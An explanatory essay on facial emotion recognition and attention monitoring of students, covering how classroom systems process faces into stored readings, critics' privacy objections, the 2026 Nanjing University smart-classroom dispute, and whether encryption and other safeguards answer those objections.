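# Facial Emotion Recognition of Students: The Privacy and Data-Protection Objections, and Whether Encryption Answers Them

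## How classroom emotion recognition works and what data it creates

Facial emotion recognition software takes an image of a face and outputs a judgement about what the person feels. It belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to detect and interpret human emotion. Companies and researchers have proposed it for advertising, job interviews, health care and border control. *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes proposed uses in education that include monitoring students' attention, detecting engagement in online lessons and adapting a course to the learner's reactions.

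Some schools and universities already use such software on their students. Critics say that it invades privacy and that a child cannot freely agree to it. Defenders reply that encryption, analysis on the student's own device and prompt deletion address the concern. The data in dispute change form several times between the camera and the teacher's screen.

### Identity, feeling and attention

Facial recognition identifies a person, or confirms their identity, from their face. The *Case study* on schools in North Ayrshire by the ICO, the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, describes a typical use. A camera at the lunch till identifies the pupil, and the software deducts the price of the meal from the pupil's account without assessing how the pupil feels.

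Facial emotion recognition can label a face "sad" or "confused" without identifying the person. Attention monitoring scores engagement from signs such as gaze or a raised head, and may not classify emotions at all. Several Chinese universities log the share of students with their heads up, along with attendance and how full the front rows are, as Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reported after the practice caused a public dispute at Nanjing University.

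People confuse these tasks partly because a single product often performs all of them. In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed what it called a smart classroom behaviour management system. Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* (2018) described cameras "with facial recognition tools" that analysed expressions and movements to judge attention. The South China Morning Post's *High school uses facial recognition cameras to see if students are dozing off* reported that the system also took attendance and noted whether each face looked happy, bored or focused. In 2024 researchers at Guilford College in the United States were designing a similar system to monitor attendance, activity and emotion, according to Privacy International's *EdTech* tracker. A school that truthfully says it does not use facial recognition may still be inferring what its students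 feel.

Face-analysing systems are common in schools, and most of them identify children. The campaign group Privacy International published a world map of cases, *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, on 9 November 2026. The largest is a planned attendance system in the Indian state of Karnataka, which would cover more than 52,000 schools and connect to the database used to verify who receives a free midday meal. The group also cites reports of facial recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. In the United States, it notes a Texas district with the technology at 32 entryways and a statewide ban in New York. Investigate Europe's *Exporting Surveillance* (2026) found that teachers in Paraná, Brazil, photograph the class with a phone and software marks who is present, for up to a million children a day.

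Privacy International names pupil "engagement" among the uses, but its worked examples are about attendance, meals and gates. The 16 school cases under its *Facial recognition* heading, dated from 2017 to 2026, all concern identity, attendance, entry or the cameras themselves, and none concerns emotion. The map is therefore a poor guide to how many schools infer emotions, but a better one to how many could start, since a school that already has cameras and a database of enrolled faces needs little more than another program.

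### From the camera to the dashboard

The EDPS divides emotion recognition into three steps: finding a face, detecting its expression, and classifying that expression as an emotional state. A working classroom system also has to capture the images, summarise the results and store them. Three university prototypes from 2026 do this in different ways. Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues describe a low-cost system that links emotion readings to a register of names (*Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement*, 2026). Nguyen, Dao and colleagues tested theirs in three Hanoi schools with pupils aged 6 to 18 (*Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition*, 2026). Li ran a single session with ten students (*Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, 2026).

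Classroom emotion recognition starts with images of the students. Ainebyona and colleagues put one small camera at the front of the room and take a frame every two seconds. Nguyen and colleagues use several cameras and can process up to 50 faces at 25 frames a second. At this point the data are ordinary images of children, and anyone who knows the class and can open the file or the live feed can name each child. Whether a file exists depends on the design. Li's system, for example, held the images in the working memory of an on-site computer and kept no raw video after the analysis.

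A detection program then searches each frame for faces. The Hanoi system describes each face with five numbers: two for the position of a box around the face, two for the box's width and height, and one for the program's confidence that the box contains a face. It discards the doubtful boxes and crops the faces from the rest, leaving a small image of each child's face with a place in the room and a time. Li's system follows a child from one frame to the next by giving overlapping boxes the same tracker number. In a class with fixed seats, anyone who has the seating plan can use a box's position to work out the child's name.

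Next come measurements. One method marks facial landmarks, which are points such as the end of the nose and the eyebrows. In video, the software follows how these points shift and works out which groups of muscles have contracted. Another method computes an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) derives from the face, in such a way that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Ainebyona and colleagues use lists of 128 numbers. To decide whether a face in the room, *a*, belongs to an enrolled student, *b*, their software computes the distance between the two lists:

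d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂₈ − b₁₂₈)²]

If the distance between the lists of numbers representing two faces is below 0.6, the software treats them as the same person and marks that student present. This step adds a name to the record. The ICO calls such a list a facial template, and whether the template or the facial landmarks count as biometric data depends on the law. The numbers would mean nothing to a teacher who opened the database, but a program using the same neural network could use them to find that child in any other footage, and she cannot replace her face as she could a lost library card.

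The emotion classifier does not need the embedding. In Ainebyona and colleagues' system, it runs in parallel on a separate copy of the face, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the system joins the two results afterwards. The classifier gives each emotion on its list a score, and the scores add up to one. For one face, it might give engagement 0.10, boredom 0.70, confusion 0.15 and frustration 0.05. The system keeps the highest score, giving the reading "bored, 0.7". The 0.7 is the model's confidence in the label, not a measure of how bored the student is.

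Engineers choose which emotions the software can report. Nguyen and colleagues use seven categories, which do not include boredom: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust and fear. Li scores engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration separately, so one student can count as both bored and frustrated. Whatever the categories, this step creates a different kind of data from the earlier steps. The camera captured a face that others in the room could also see, but the software records a claim about the child's inner state that nobody had written down before.

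A teacher cannot follow a stream of readings while teaching, so the software condenses them. In Hanoi it takes a window of time, such as a minute, and computes for each emotion an average γ of the confidence scores of the faces that received that label. It then multiplies each average by a weight β and adds up the results:

class score = β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + … + β₇γ₇

The weights range from 0.5 for a neutral face to 0.9 for fear. The software subtracts a penalty when the score fluctuates, and smooths it by combining 70 per cent of the previous value with 30 per cent of the new one. It then gives the whole class one of four labels: active participation, attentive listening, passive presence or disengaged. The label doesn't identify any child, but the software has to read every child's face to compute it, and whether it keeps those individual readings depends on how the system is configured.

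Ainebyona and colleagues' online dashboard shows the teacher a bar chart of the class's mood and how that mood changed over the lesson. It also keeps a profile of each student with that student's emotion history. Commercial products in China went further some years ago. Longreads' *Intelligent Education and China's Grand AI Experiment* (2019) quotes a weekly report, also available to parents, on a pupil who had spent "94.08 percent of class time focusing" and had answered one question in English class.

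The final step is storage. The database of Ainebyona and colleagues adds a row for every reading, recording the student's identifier, the lesson, the emotion, the confidence and the time. These records are easy to reuse for other purposes. The Hangzhou school said that its system also supervised the teachers. Peking University's *University of Science and Technology of China’s Smart Education Analysis System* reports that the University of Science and Technology of China has built a framework for evaluating teaching on its classroom-behaviour data. Nguyen and colleagues, who had the consent of the pupils' guardians, want to connect their system to schools' coursework software to compare emotions with quiz results and assessment scores. They also offer their research data on request by e-mail.

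The police may also be interested. In Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, 144 of the 218 facial recognition cameras in schools feed the police department, according to Privacy International's case list. School records also last a long time. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* describes how a child's digital record in England begins at birth and in many cases follows the person well into adulthood.

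### One lesson, counted

A system that reads each face in a class of 30 once a second would make 2,700 readings of each student in a 45-minute lesson, or 81,000 in total. If it scored seven emotions in each reading, as the Hanoi classifier does, it would produce 567,000 scores.

One reading a second is a moderate rate. The two-second interval used by Ainebyona and colleagues would produce 40,500 readings per lesson, and the 25 frames a second that the Hanoi system can handle would produce just over two million. At one reading a second, one lesson a day over a 190-day school year would produce 15.4 million readings of the same 30 children.

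At four bytes each, all 567,000 scores fit into about 2.3 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. Video takes up far more space, which gives a school a practical reason to delete it that doesn't apply to the scores. A school can sincerely promise not to keep the video and still have the whole emotional record of the lesson.

### Who is responsible for the data, and what encryption does

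Personal data are any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or with the help of other information, even without a name. In Li's trial, the instructor reviewed scores filed under tracker numbers but also controlled the list that matched those numbers to students, so each score was still personal data for the instructor.

The controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data. For schools, it is usually the school or the education authority. In North Ayrshire, the authority had to decide whether to use facial recognition at the lunch till. The vendor supplies the software and often runs the servers, normally on the controller's instructions. The controller may know very little about what the vendor's product does, even though their roles are clearly divided on paper. The Austrian data-protection authority ruled in 2025 on a case involving Microsoft's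 software for schools. According to Privacy International's tracker, when students tried to use their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's general data-protection law, Microsoft sent them to their schools, which had almost no information to give.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret string of digits too long to guess, can read them. Encryption in transit protects data while they travel over a network, for instance from the classroom to the vendor's server, and encryption at rest protects them while they are stored on a disk. A thief who steals that disk without the key cannot decipher the 81,000 readings.

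The system has to decrypt the readings for a teacher to use them. The classifier needs an unencrypted image of a face, unless the designers use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data, and the dashboard has to show readable results. Encryption keeps the data from outsiders as long as the key stays secret, but limiting what the key holder does with the data requires rules on access, purpose and deletion, and someone to enforce them. Encryption isn't designed to stop a teacher who logs in to the dashboard from looking up one girl's 2,700 readings, printing them, showing them to her parents or handing them to the head.

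## The case that reading students' faces is itself the harm

The main critics of emotion recognition in schools worry less about outsiders than about how the school itself uses the readings, and some object to taking the readings at all.

In a submission for a United Nations report on the right to education, Privacy International asked governments to ensure strong data security in educational technology generally, but to ban facial recognition and emotion recognition in schools. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a Washington research centre, went further and called for a ban on emotion recognition everywhere. It did so in comments to the Dutch data-protection authority, which was working out how to interpret the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. The free-expression organisation Article 19 had called for a ban in January 2021, in a study of China's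 emotion recognition market. The EDPS was more reserved in its briefing of the same year, which sets out the risks but does not represent its official policy.

Between them, these organisations argue that inferring a child's feelings is itself an intrusion, that observation changes how students behave, that schools reuse the data, and that students cannot leave. None of these arguments depends on the readings being wrong. EPIC thinks the software does not work, but holds that the harms matter "whether or not the systems themselves function as intended".

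### Intrusion without an audience

A pupil may keep a straight face in class because she does not want anyone to know she is upset, and the software may still score her face as sad. The EDPS warns that such programs may detect slight muscle movements people do not know they are making, and that this adds to an unpleasant feeling of exposure. People normally have some control over how much of their feelings they show, and to whom. On this argument, the pupil loses that control when the software produces the reading, whatever happens to the reading afterwards.

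The software can also reveal information about a student's mental health. According to the EDPS, a lack of facial expression can point to alexithymia, difficulty recognising or describing one's own feelings, which can accompany severe psychiatric disorders. A long record of a student's emotions may reveal depression. A school that only wanted to measure attention could end up holding something close to a medical file on a child.

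The obvious objection is that software is not a person. Someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs its owner even if he tells nobody, because he now knows what it says. If a program computes "sad, 0.6" and erases the number before anyone sees it, nobody has learned anything from it, so it is hard to say what the pupil has lost.

Critics can reply that the school should not have tried to infer students' emotions in the first place. In data-protection terms, this objection concerns necessity and proportionality, meaning whether the school needs the inference to achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. The EDPS wants an assessment for each use, because an organisation may otherwise adopt the technology based on a decision made in a different context. EPIC thinks emotion recognition in schools fails the test, and suggests more counselling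 for students in distress. A teacher who wants to know whether the class is following can ask a question or set a short quiz.

This reply works against any school that cannot show a need, but it does not prove that every inference harms the child. In practice, readings are rarely erased before anyone sees them, because schools buy these systems to see the results. Once a teacher can see that the system has labelled a straight-faced pupil "sad", the diary comparison holds.

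The intrusion needs no leak. It happens whenever the classifier does its job, and a more accurate classifier would make it worse.

### Behaviour in front of the camera

People change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them, which psychologists call reactivity. The EDPS expects some people to censor themselves or avoid places that use emotion recognition. Privacy International compares a monitored school to a prison, and argues that children need room to explore, take risks and learn from their mistakes. It also warns that students find it harder to ask for help if they fear adults will judge them by their data.

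Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of surveillance. Privacy International cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research group, of students whose schools monitor what they do online. About half agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of the monitoring, and eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for. Those students were reacting to software that follows their online activity, not to cameras that score their faces, and survey answers are weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour.

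Reports from Chinese universities come closer, although they concern attention monitoring, not emotions. Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China’s AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026) describes Han Yanyan, a lecturer who arrived for her first class in September to find the room full of cameras. She had planned to chat with her students about socialising and using AI for homework, but she dropped her usual jokes, kept to the textbook and second-guessed every sentence in case the system flagged a remark as off-topic. She also repeatedly told students to look up at her, which broke the flow of her teaching. Her anxiety eased after several months, when she noticed that no colleague had been disciplined over the data. This suggests that much of it came from fear of the consequences, though she still could not ignore the cameras.

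Students also adapt to being monitored. 马 (2026), in *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, recalls a 2025 magazine investigation in which students were told to look up whatever happened, because a camera was filming. This makes the benefits universities report hard to interpret. According to 何 (2026), in *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, one university said that attendance rose by 16 per cent and students' attention by 14 per cent after it installed a monitoring system. If the system judges attention by raised heads, students who pose for the camera would produce the same rise in measured attention.

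A defender could fairly say that changing behaviour is the point, and that a pupil who no longer sleeps through mathematics is better off. But a camera that discourages sleeping may also discourage a puzzled frown or a long look out of the window while thinking, and a teacher would not want to lose either.

This harm can occur without a leak, or even a working camera, because students who believe a camera is scoring them will behave as if it is. Encryption might reassure a student who fears hackers, but it wouldn't help one who objects to the teacher seeing the score.

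### From teaching aid to evidence

EPIC calls it "mission-creep" when an organisation reuses data beyond the purpose it first declared. Its clearest examples again come from online monitoring. Some schools tracked students' searches about sexual orientation and gender identity, supposedly to prevent self-harm or catch searches for sexual material, and outed students to their parents and school administrators by doing so. EPIC also cites a Center for Democracy and Technology finding that monitoring led more to discipline than to safety.

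Face-reading products can be built to reuse the emotion data they collect. EPIC describes a Chinese firm that combines emotion recognition with academic results to sort students into types. Students of the "falsely earnest type" listen attentively but get bad grades. Another system forecasts students' grades from their emotions, past grades and the time they take to answer questions. A child's frowns during a difficult unit could therefore affect a forecast of next year's grades.

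Universities can also use the data against teachers. Students at Jiangnan University and Southern Medical University told Sixth Tone that staff had told them teachers are now evaluated partly on the share of students with their heads raised and the number of occupied front-row seats. At a university in Anhui province, any staff member who logged in could see every instructor's records until teachers objected and the university restricted access.

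Universities wanted such figures before they had the software. *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), in 中国新闻周刊, reports that at Wuhan University's school of urban design, attendance and how many students have their heads up together make up 30 per cent of the general assessment of classroom teaching. The magazine gives this as an example of inspection by people. A teacher who ranks in the university's bottom ten twice in a row cannot be lead instructor on a course the following term. Software would supply such a scheme with figures from every lesson.

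But reuse is not inevitable. The same magazine interviewed an associate professor at a university in Shaanxi province that put cameras in all its multimedia classrooms several years ago. He said the university does not use the figures they produce to decide pay, promotion or students' marks. Purpose limitation, the data-protection rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose, would require similar restraint from every school. A school could therefore answer the reuse argument with a firm rule, though the managers who write the rule are often the ones who would like to use the data. 北京青年报's *智慧教室不能沦为课堂监控工具* (2026) complained that there are still no clear rules on who may collect data about students' expressions and movements, who may use them, and how long anyone may keep them.

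The data can also be reused without a leak. A head of department who opens a teacher's file, or a tutor who looks up a student's attention score before marking an essay, has a password and may well have permission.

### No other classroom to go to

The EDPS lists avoidance among the likely reactions to emotion-reading cameras, but a pupil cannot leave her classroom the way a shopper can go to another shop. Privacy International points out that schooling is compulsory, that families who refuse a data-intensive product risk having their child excluded in class, and that they often cannot move the child to a school that shares their concerns. EPIC adds that the systems cover the whole class, whatever any one student wants. These facts also raise the legal question of whether anyone can validly consent, but the argument here is more about the power schools hold over students than about consent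 procedures.

Being unable to leave makes the other harms worse. An unpleasant system in a shop drives customers away, so the owner has a reason to remove it. A school that installs one loses almost no pupils and may take their silence for approval. A child who is uncomfortable under the camera on the first day of term faces it on the other 189 days of the school year. Keeping the data secure would not help her, because she would still be unable to avoid the camera.

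### The dispute at Nanjing University

These arguments came up together in November 2026 at Nanjing University, one of China's leading universities. The university had spent the summer upgrading teaching equipment in 113 public classrooms on its Xianlin campus, under a contract worth about 31.5 million yuan (4.7 million dollars). Students then received a notice that the system would record attendance in certain teachers' courses for a week. In *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议*, 王 (2026) reported for the news site The Paper that the tender listed face detection, facial recognition, automatic headcounts and a measure of the share of students with their heads up. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), the system can also reportedly track whether lecturers are standing, sitting or walking about, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussion.

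A leaked screenshot showed three camera views of a lecture hall above a row of figures: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 per cent and a "heads-up" rate of 92.63 per cent. The last figure means that seven of the 95 students had their heads down. Around the same time, a teacher told a class group chat that the attendance data would directly affect coursework marks and that students might even lose their exam result. Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent. They feared that the university and its suppliers might hold their facial data, and some said that counting raised heads made them uncomfortable even if the software did not identify anyone.

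A headcount alone could not have lowered anyone's mark, because it does not show who the 64 missing students were. To mark individuals down, the university would have needed their names, from a signed list or from the facial recognition in the tender. The students who feared for their grades were therefore partly afraid that the university would turn on facial recognition in the same equipment.

The university responded on 4 November in a statement reprinted in 中国科技网's *南京大学发布情况说明* (2026). It said it planned only to pilot attendance counting, to inform teaching reform, and denied that attendance would affect marks. It also said the system did not collect facial or other biometric data in teaching, or carry out facial recognition, without authorisation. The university said it had stopped counting raised heads because students now learn in more varied ways in class. It added that someone supervising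 a class online had captured the screenshot at its Suzhou campus in May.

The Suzhou explanation places the screenshot at another campus some months earlier, but does not account for the raised-head figure in it. The promise about facial recognition covers only its use "without authorisation", and the statement does not specify whose authorisation would be enough. 时代周报's *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (2026) asked why the university had bought functions it did not intend to use, and who controlled whether they were switched on. The newspaper found the word "face" eight times in the technical requirements and "heads-up rate" three times. The contract included 115 media units with built-in face detection, facial recognition and raised-head algorithms, at 7,000 yuan each, for a total of 805,000 yuan, or about 2.6 per cent of the contract. Some other items also supported face detection or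 recognition, so the full amount is higher, but the functions that caused the outcry seem to have been a cheap extra in a large order for classroom equipment.

The official defence came on 6 November, when the national platform for refuting education rumours said, according to 新京报's *智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026), that people had mistaken options in a tender for functions in use, and group attendance counts for individual students' scores. The second point is fair, since the screenshot showed only totals for the whole class. The first is weaker once the equipment is installed, because a university can start using an option it has already paid for without buying anything more or telling anyone. The platform also advised universities to tell students and staff beforehand what a system can do, what the data are for, whether it involves biometrics and what the alternatives are.

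The Nanjing system monitored attention, and the students were mostly adults. Nothing in the published accounts shows it inferring emotions, so the dispute supports the arguments about behaviour and reuse better than the argument about inner states. 沈 (2026), in *一流学府何必强求抬头率？*, thought that students might sit up and look ahead just to earn better coursework marks, which he considered the opposite of honest study. The university said the screenshot came from someone watching a class as part of online supervision, so the software must already have decrypted the picture for that person.

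In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School had already gone further with younger students, using cameras that logged their moods along with attendance. All four arguments apply to its system: it recorded feelings, it did so in plain view of the pupils, it served management as well as teaching, and the pupils could not easily go elsewhere.

Such systems continued to appear after public criticism. In 2019 China Pharmaceutical University, also in Nanjing, tried facial recognition for attendance and classroom discipline. A few days after the news broke, an official at the education ministry urged schools to be very careful with the technology. According to 时代周报, Nanchang University bought cameras with facial recognition in 2024 to catch students sleeping or using their phones in class.

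### A teacher's glance

A defender of facial emotion recognition can ask why software may not read students' faces when teachers always have. Good teachers do it on purpose. They notice a frown and explain the point again, or see that a child has been crying and talk to them quietly after the lesson. Teachers are allowed to read faces even though they also misjudge children and hold grudges.

The comparison with a teacher does weaken the argument that inferring a feeling is an intrusion in itself, because teachers routinely infer what their students feel. Critics can reply that software may detect unconscious movements that a teacher would miss, but this is a difference of degree, since perceptive teachers also notice things that children are trying to hide.

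The first of the more important differences is scale. A teacher who looked at each of 30 pupils for two seconds would need a minute to get round the class, so in a 45-minute lesson she could look at each child 45 times if she did nothing else. Software that read every child's face once a second would take 2,700 readings of each, 60 times as many, and would read pupils at the back as often as those at the front.

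A teacher's memory of a lesson also differs from a database's record of it. She comes away with a few impressions, which she weighs against everything else she knows about the children. One lecturer told 中国新闻周刊 that only about 10 per cent of the students in his class keep their heads up throughout. This did not worry him, because the best-liked teacher in his own student days had done no better. A database stores a yawn at 9.14 and a smile at 9.15 as two equal entries, without the late night or the joke that caused them. The EDPS notes that the software does not explain what triggered an emotion.

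The teacher's impressions also fade, so a child who was miserable in October can usually start afresh in January, whereas stored readings remain unchanged until someone deletes them. The EDPS argues that people need control over which periods go into a history of their emotions, since an inference may stop being valid after a time. Readings from the worst month of a thirteen-year-old's life, for example, should be allowed to lapse.

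Finally, a glance informs only the teacher, who knows the child and can ask her what is wrong. To pass on what she saw, the teacher has to put it into her own words and take responsibility for them. A dashboard can show the same reading to a parent, or to a head or inspector who has never met the child, and the reading looks like a measurement. The EDPS observes that people usually treat such results as facts rather than as a reason to find out more.

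Human observers can cause the same harm if an institution organises them the same way. At one university in Henan province, teachers patrol every class and note raised heads and phone use, and the college posts poor results in a staff group chat. A lecturer there told 中国新闻周刊 that the results do not affect awards but do embarrass the teacher concerned. The scheme uses no software, but it is very different from a glance because it is systematic and its results go to management.

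A system that erased each reading within seconds and showed it only to the teacher would be closer to a teacher's glance. It would leave no record to reuse, and nobody outside the room would learn that a child had looked unhappy. But the child would still spend the lesson, which she could not leave, in front of a camera that checked her face every second.

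## The case for emotion recognition with safeguards

Some defenders of facial emotion recognition work in learning analytics, which uses data about students to improve teaching. Others sell the software or run schools. They argue that the software can get help to students who need it but whom a teacher would overlook, and that technical safeguards can protect those students' privacy.

### The students a teacher overlooks

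Ka Tim Chu, vice principal of True Light College in Hong Kong, used to watch his students' faces to judge how they were coping with the work. When the pandemic moved most of his lessons online, he turned to 4 Little Trees, a learning platform that reads expressions through the camera on a student's computer or tablet during tests and homework. CNN (2021) reported that he expected the benefits to outlast the pandemic. The software can monitor every student in a large class, which a teacher cannot. Viola Lam, a former teacher who founded the company behind it, recalled that she did not know certain students were struggling until their exam results arrived, too late to help them.

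The same reasoning applies to a lecture hall. Jisc, a British agency that advises universities on digital technology, describes in its *Use Case* how software might alert the lecturer to struggling students, possibly during the lecture, and detect confused or distressed people in the library. Students who are confused but too shy to raise a hand would benefit most.

Software can also respond without involving a teacher. Sidney D'Mello, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, uses webcams and eye-trackers to detect when a student's mind is wandering, so that the software can intervene. Herold (2018) reported in *How (and Why) Ed-Tech Companies Are Tracking Students’ Feelings* that the students in this project had consented. According to Jisc, the ESG business school in Paris planned software that would detect when online students stopped paying attention and quiz them on the part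 they had missed.

Some defenders have disabled students in mind. Lam's son has moderate autism and at six could not put his feelings into words, though his face and behaviour showed his unease. This was one of her reasons for founding her company, according to *WE DARE TO VENTURE #08*, a profile by Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology hub that supported the company. InnovationHub's *SEN classroom* describes another system, tried out in schools in Hong Kong and education centres in Singapore. It analyses video and vital signs so that one therapist can teach several pupils with special educational needs, because most families cannot afford one-to-one training.

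A child who cannot say that she is upset might benefit the most from software that reads her emotions correctly, but the software may also be more likely to misread her. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 132 university students in Australia about such systems in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*. One participant on the autism spectrum expected to attract unnecessary attention because of unusual facial expressions and a lack of normal eye contact.

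### Evidence that it helps

By early 2021, 83 schools in Hong Kong used 4 Little Trees, up from 34 a year earlier, at a price of 10 to 49 dollars per student per course. Lam told CNN that students who learn with it do 10 per cent better in exams. A trade-press profile, APAC CIOOutlook's *Find Solution Ai Limited*, reports a test with 300 students whose average score rose by "as much as 10 points". These claims differ, because a 10 per cent gain for a student who usually gets 50 marks out of 100 is five marks, not ten.

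Neither account mentions a control group, and scores can rise over a term simply because students have learned more. The platform also gives each student tailored exercises and game-style tests, so even a real gain might come from the extra practice rather than the emotion recognition. A fair test would compare the full platform with the same platform with emotion recognition switched off.

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison for a mathematics tutor built on a large language model, a program that generates text. Thirty people aged 15 to 55 each used the tutor with and without emotion recognition. When it was on, the tutor judged their mood from their typed messages and faces, challenged those who seemed positive and encouraged those who seemed unhappy.

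Participants were generally more satisfied with the emotion-aware tutor, and their positive expressions lasted slightly longer, 1.14 seconds on average against 0.93 (p = 0.046). The same test found no significant difference in negative or neutral expressions, and three independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Participants also took mathematics tests before and after, but the reported results do not cover whether anyone's mathematics improved more. Most participants belonged to the university that built the tutor, and the researchers acknowledge that children might want something quite different from a tutor.

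The paper's most prominent result, a 23-point gain, comes from an experiment separate from this trial, which used emotion labels derived from the student's text rather than from faces. A scoring program compared the tutor's replies with reference replies and rated the tutor's better 82 per cent of the time when the tutor received the labels, and 59 per cent of the time when it did not. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more detailed instructions to the tutor, the figure was 46 per cent with or without the labels.

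Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, report larger effects. Their system, developed at Hebei Open University in China, estimates emotions from images, sound and text, notifies the instructor and sends students personal recommendations. They report 93.3 per cent accuracy, 3.01 times more interaction between students within 30 minutes, and a 9.97 per cent improvement in performance. Their abstract gives neither the number of students nor the comparison behind these figures, so the gains are impossible to interpret. Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, likewise reports 15 per cent more participation and 12 per cent better performance. That trial ran on the course platform Moodle and analysed the data on students' own devices.

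One trial, *SetEasy* (Xie, Yang and Liu, 2026), followed 23 first-year students in an ordinary classroom at a secondary school in southern China for four weeks. Wristbands recorded signals such as pulse and skin temperature, while a camera logged behaviour including raised hands, smiles and yawns. A program predicted each student's engagement and proposed a new seating plan every week. Average engagement rose from 0.30 to 0.70, but there was no comparison class that kept its old seats, so the novelty of moving around or the approaching end of the school year could explain some of the rise. The paper also reports an improvement of about 45 per cent after seven cycles, which fits neither those figures nor four weeks of weekly changes.

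Defenders therefore have good reasons to expect some students to benefit, but the evidence that facial emotion recognition helps them is weak. None of these trials shows that it improved students' learning.

### From secure data to acceptable use

Developers seldom set out their answer to the privacy objection in full. Put together from what they say about their systems, it runs like this:

1. Emotion recognition threatens students' privacy because the data might be exposed.
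2. Encryption, local processing, deletion of the video and class-level totals remove the exposure.
3. A system with these safeguards therefore meets the privacy objection.

Jisc reports that developers respond to worries about misuse and security by encrypting the data and storing it only while it is in use. In the attention-monitoring system described in *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (2026), software blurs the faces in each frame before analysing it, saves only the outline of each body and the direction of each gaze, then deletes the frame. The paper presents this as ensuring compliance with FERPA, the US federal law on student records. *Automated Visual Attention Detection using Mobile Eye Tracking in Behavioral Classroom Studies* (2025) claims only that analysing video live, without recording it, protects privacy "to a significant extent". Li, whose trial with ten students kept no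 video, considers the system compatible with European-style limits on data collection, provided the school controls access to the computer.

The second step is partly an engineering claim, and it can fail for ordinary reasons. Xie and colleagues write that their system never writes raw data to disk, but they also describe the cameras and wristbands uploading their data after each class to a folder on the classroom computer. Lam says that 4 Little Trees does not video students' faces but does record "facial muscle data", from which it infers emotions. In its Apple app store listing for *4LittleTrees*, Find Solution Artificial Intelligence declares that the app may link usage data to a user's identity and use them to track that person across other companies' apps and websites. The declaration does not mention faces or emotions, so it is unclear whether the muscle data count as usage data.

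Even if every safeguard worked perfectly, the conclusion would still depend on the first step, the claim that the danger lies in exposure. "Exposure" can mean two things. If it means that hackers or other outsiders see the data, good security can largely prevent it, but the critics were mostly worried about the school. If it also covers the teacher, the head and the parents, encryption doesn't remove it, because those people are meant to see the readings. The argument seems to work only if developers use the first meaning when they describe their safeguards and the second when they declare the objection met.

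Students seem to care about both data breaches and who learns how they feel. Han and colleagues asked participants to rate 18 possible concerns, and the participants worried more about others, including teachers, learning their emotional states than about data breaches. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Stirling, told Herold that breaches were the most obvious risk but not the worst. He worried more that schools and companies would use detailed information about feelings to nudge students towards an idealised model of the "good student". They could do this even if the system were perfectly secure.

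A defender can argue that safeguards make the remaining intrusion small enough for the benefits to outweigh it, without claiming that they answer the objection. D'Mello came close to this argument when he acknowledged the privacy concerns but thought some risk was necessary to pursue a promising form of teaching. The argument is stronger than that claim because it doesn't assume that exposure is the only harm, but it depends on whether the trials show real benefits.

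### Three versions of the safeguards

The safeguards answer the critics to different degrees, depending mainly on who sees the results. The school can run the system and encrypt the data, the system can give the teacher only class totals, or it can show the output only to the student.

**The school runs the system and encrypts the data.** 4 Little Trees reports on each student's strengths, weaknesses and motivation, so a teacher can find the child who needs help. This version keeps all of the promised benefit. Encryption protects the children's data from thieves, but it does not answer any of the critics' four arguments, which concern intrusion, changed behaviour, reuse and the lack of any way to opt out.

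If the software shows the teacher only class totals and deletes individual readings at once, the teacher never learns that one straight-faced pupil seemed sad, and no tutor can look up her history before marking an essay. This answers the objection about reuse as far as students are concerned, and much of the objection about intrusion. Totals can still reveal individuals, however. If the dashboard shows one sad face, then none after a girl goes to the toilet, the teacher knows whose face it was.

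Reporting only class totals does little to protect teachers, because managers can judge them by a class figure as easily as by figures for named students. Students still cannot leave the room, and they still have an incentive to pose for the camera. In an essay translated by China Digital Times, the blogger Ye Kefei discussed the raised-head figure at Nanjing University and pointed out that an algorithm cannot tell a student bent over a textbook from one who is not learning, or a daydreamer with his head up from one who is listening.

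This version also loses some of the benefits defenders promised. A teacher who learns that four pupils out of 30 are confused can explain the point again, but she still doesn't know which four, so a shy student can go unnoticed. A school that needs only totals may not need to read faces. *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education* (2025), a review of classroom systems, proposes a low-risk set-up that uses heat sensors with as few as 8 by 8 pixels, floor sensors and noise meters. A computer in the classroom sends the teacher engagement scores for each area of the room and deletes the raw data within minutes or hours.

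**Only the student sees the result.** The system in *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback* (2026) gives adults practising presentations feedback on their own videos, including descriptions of the emotions they express. Its 30-day trial compared each learner's presentations before and after, but it had no control group and counted only people who had spent at least five minutes with the tutor. Practice and motivation could therefore account for an improvement.

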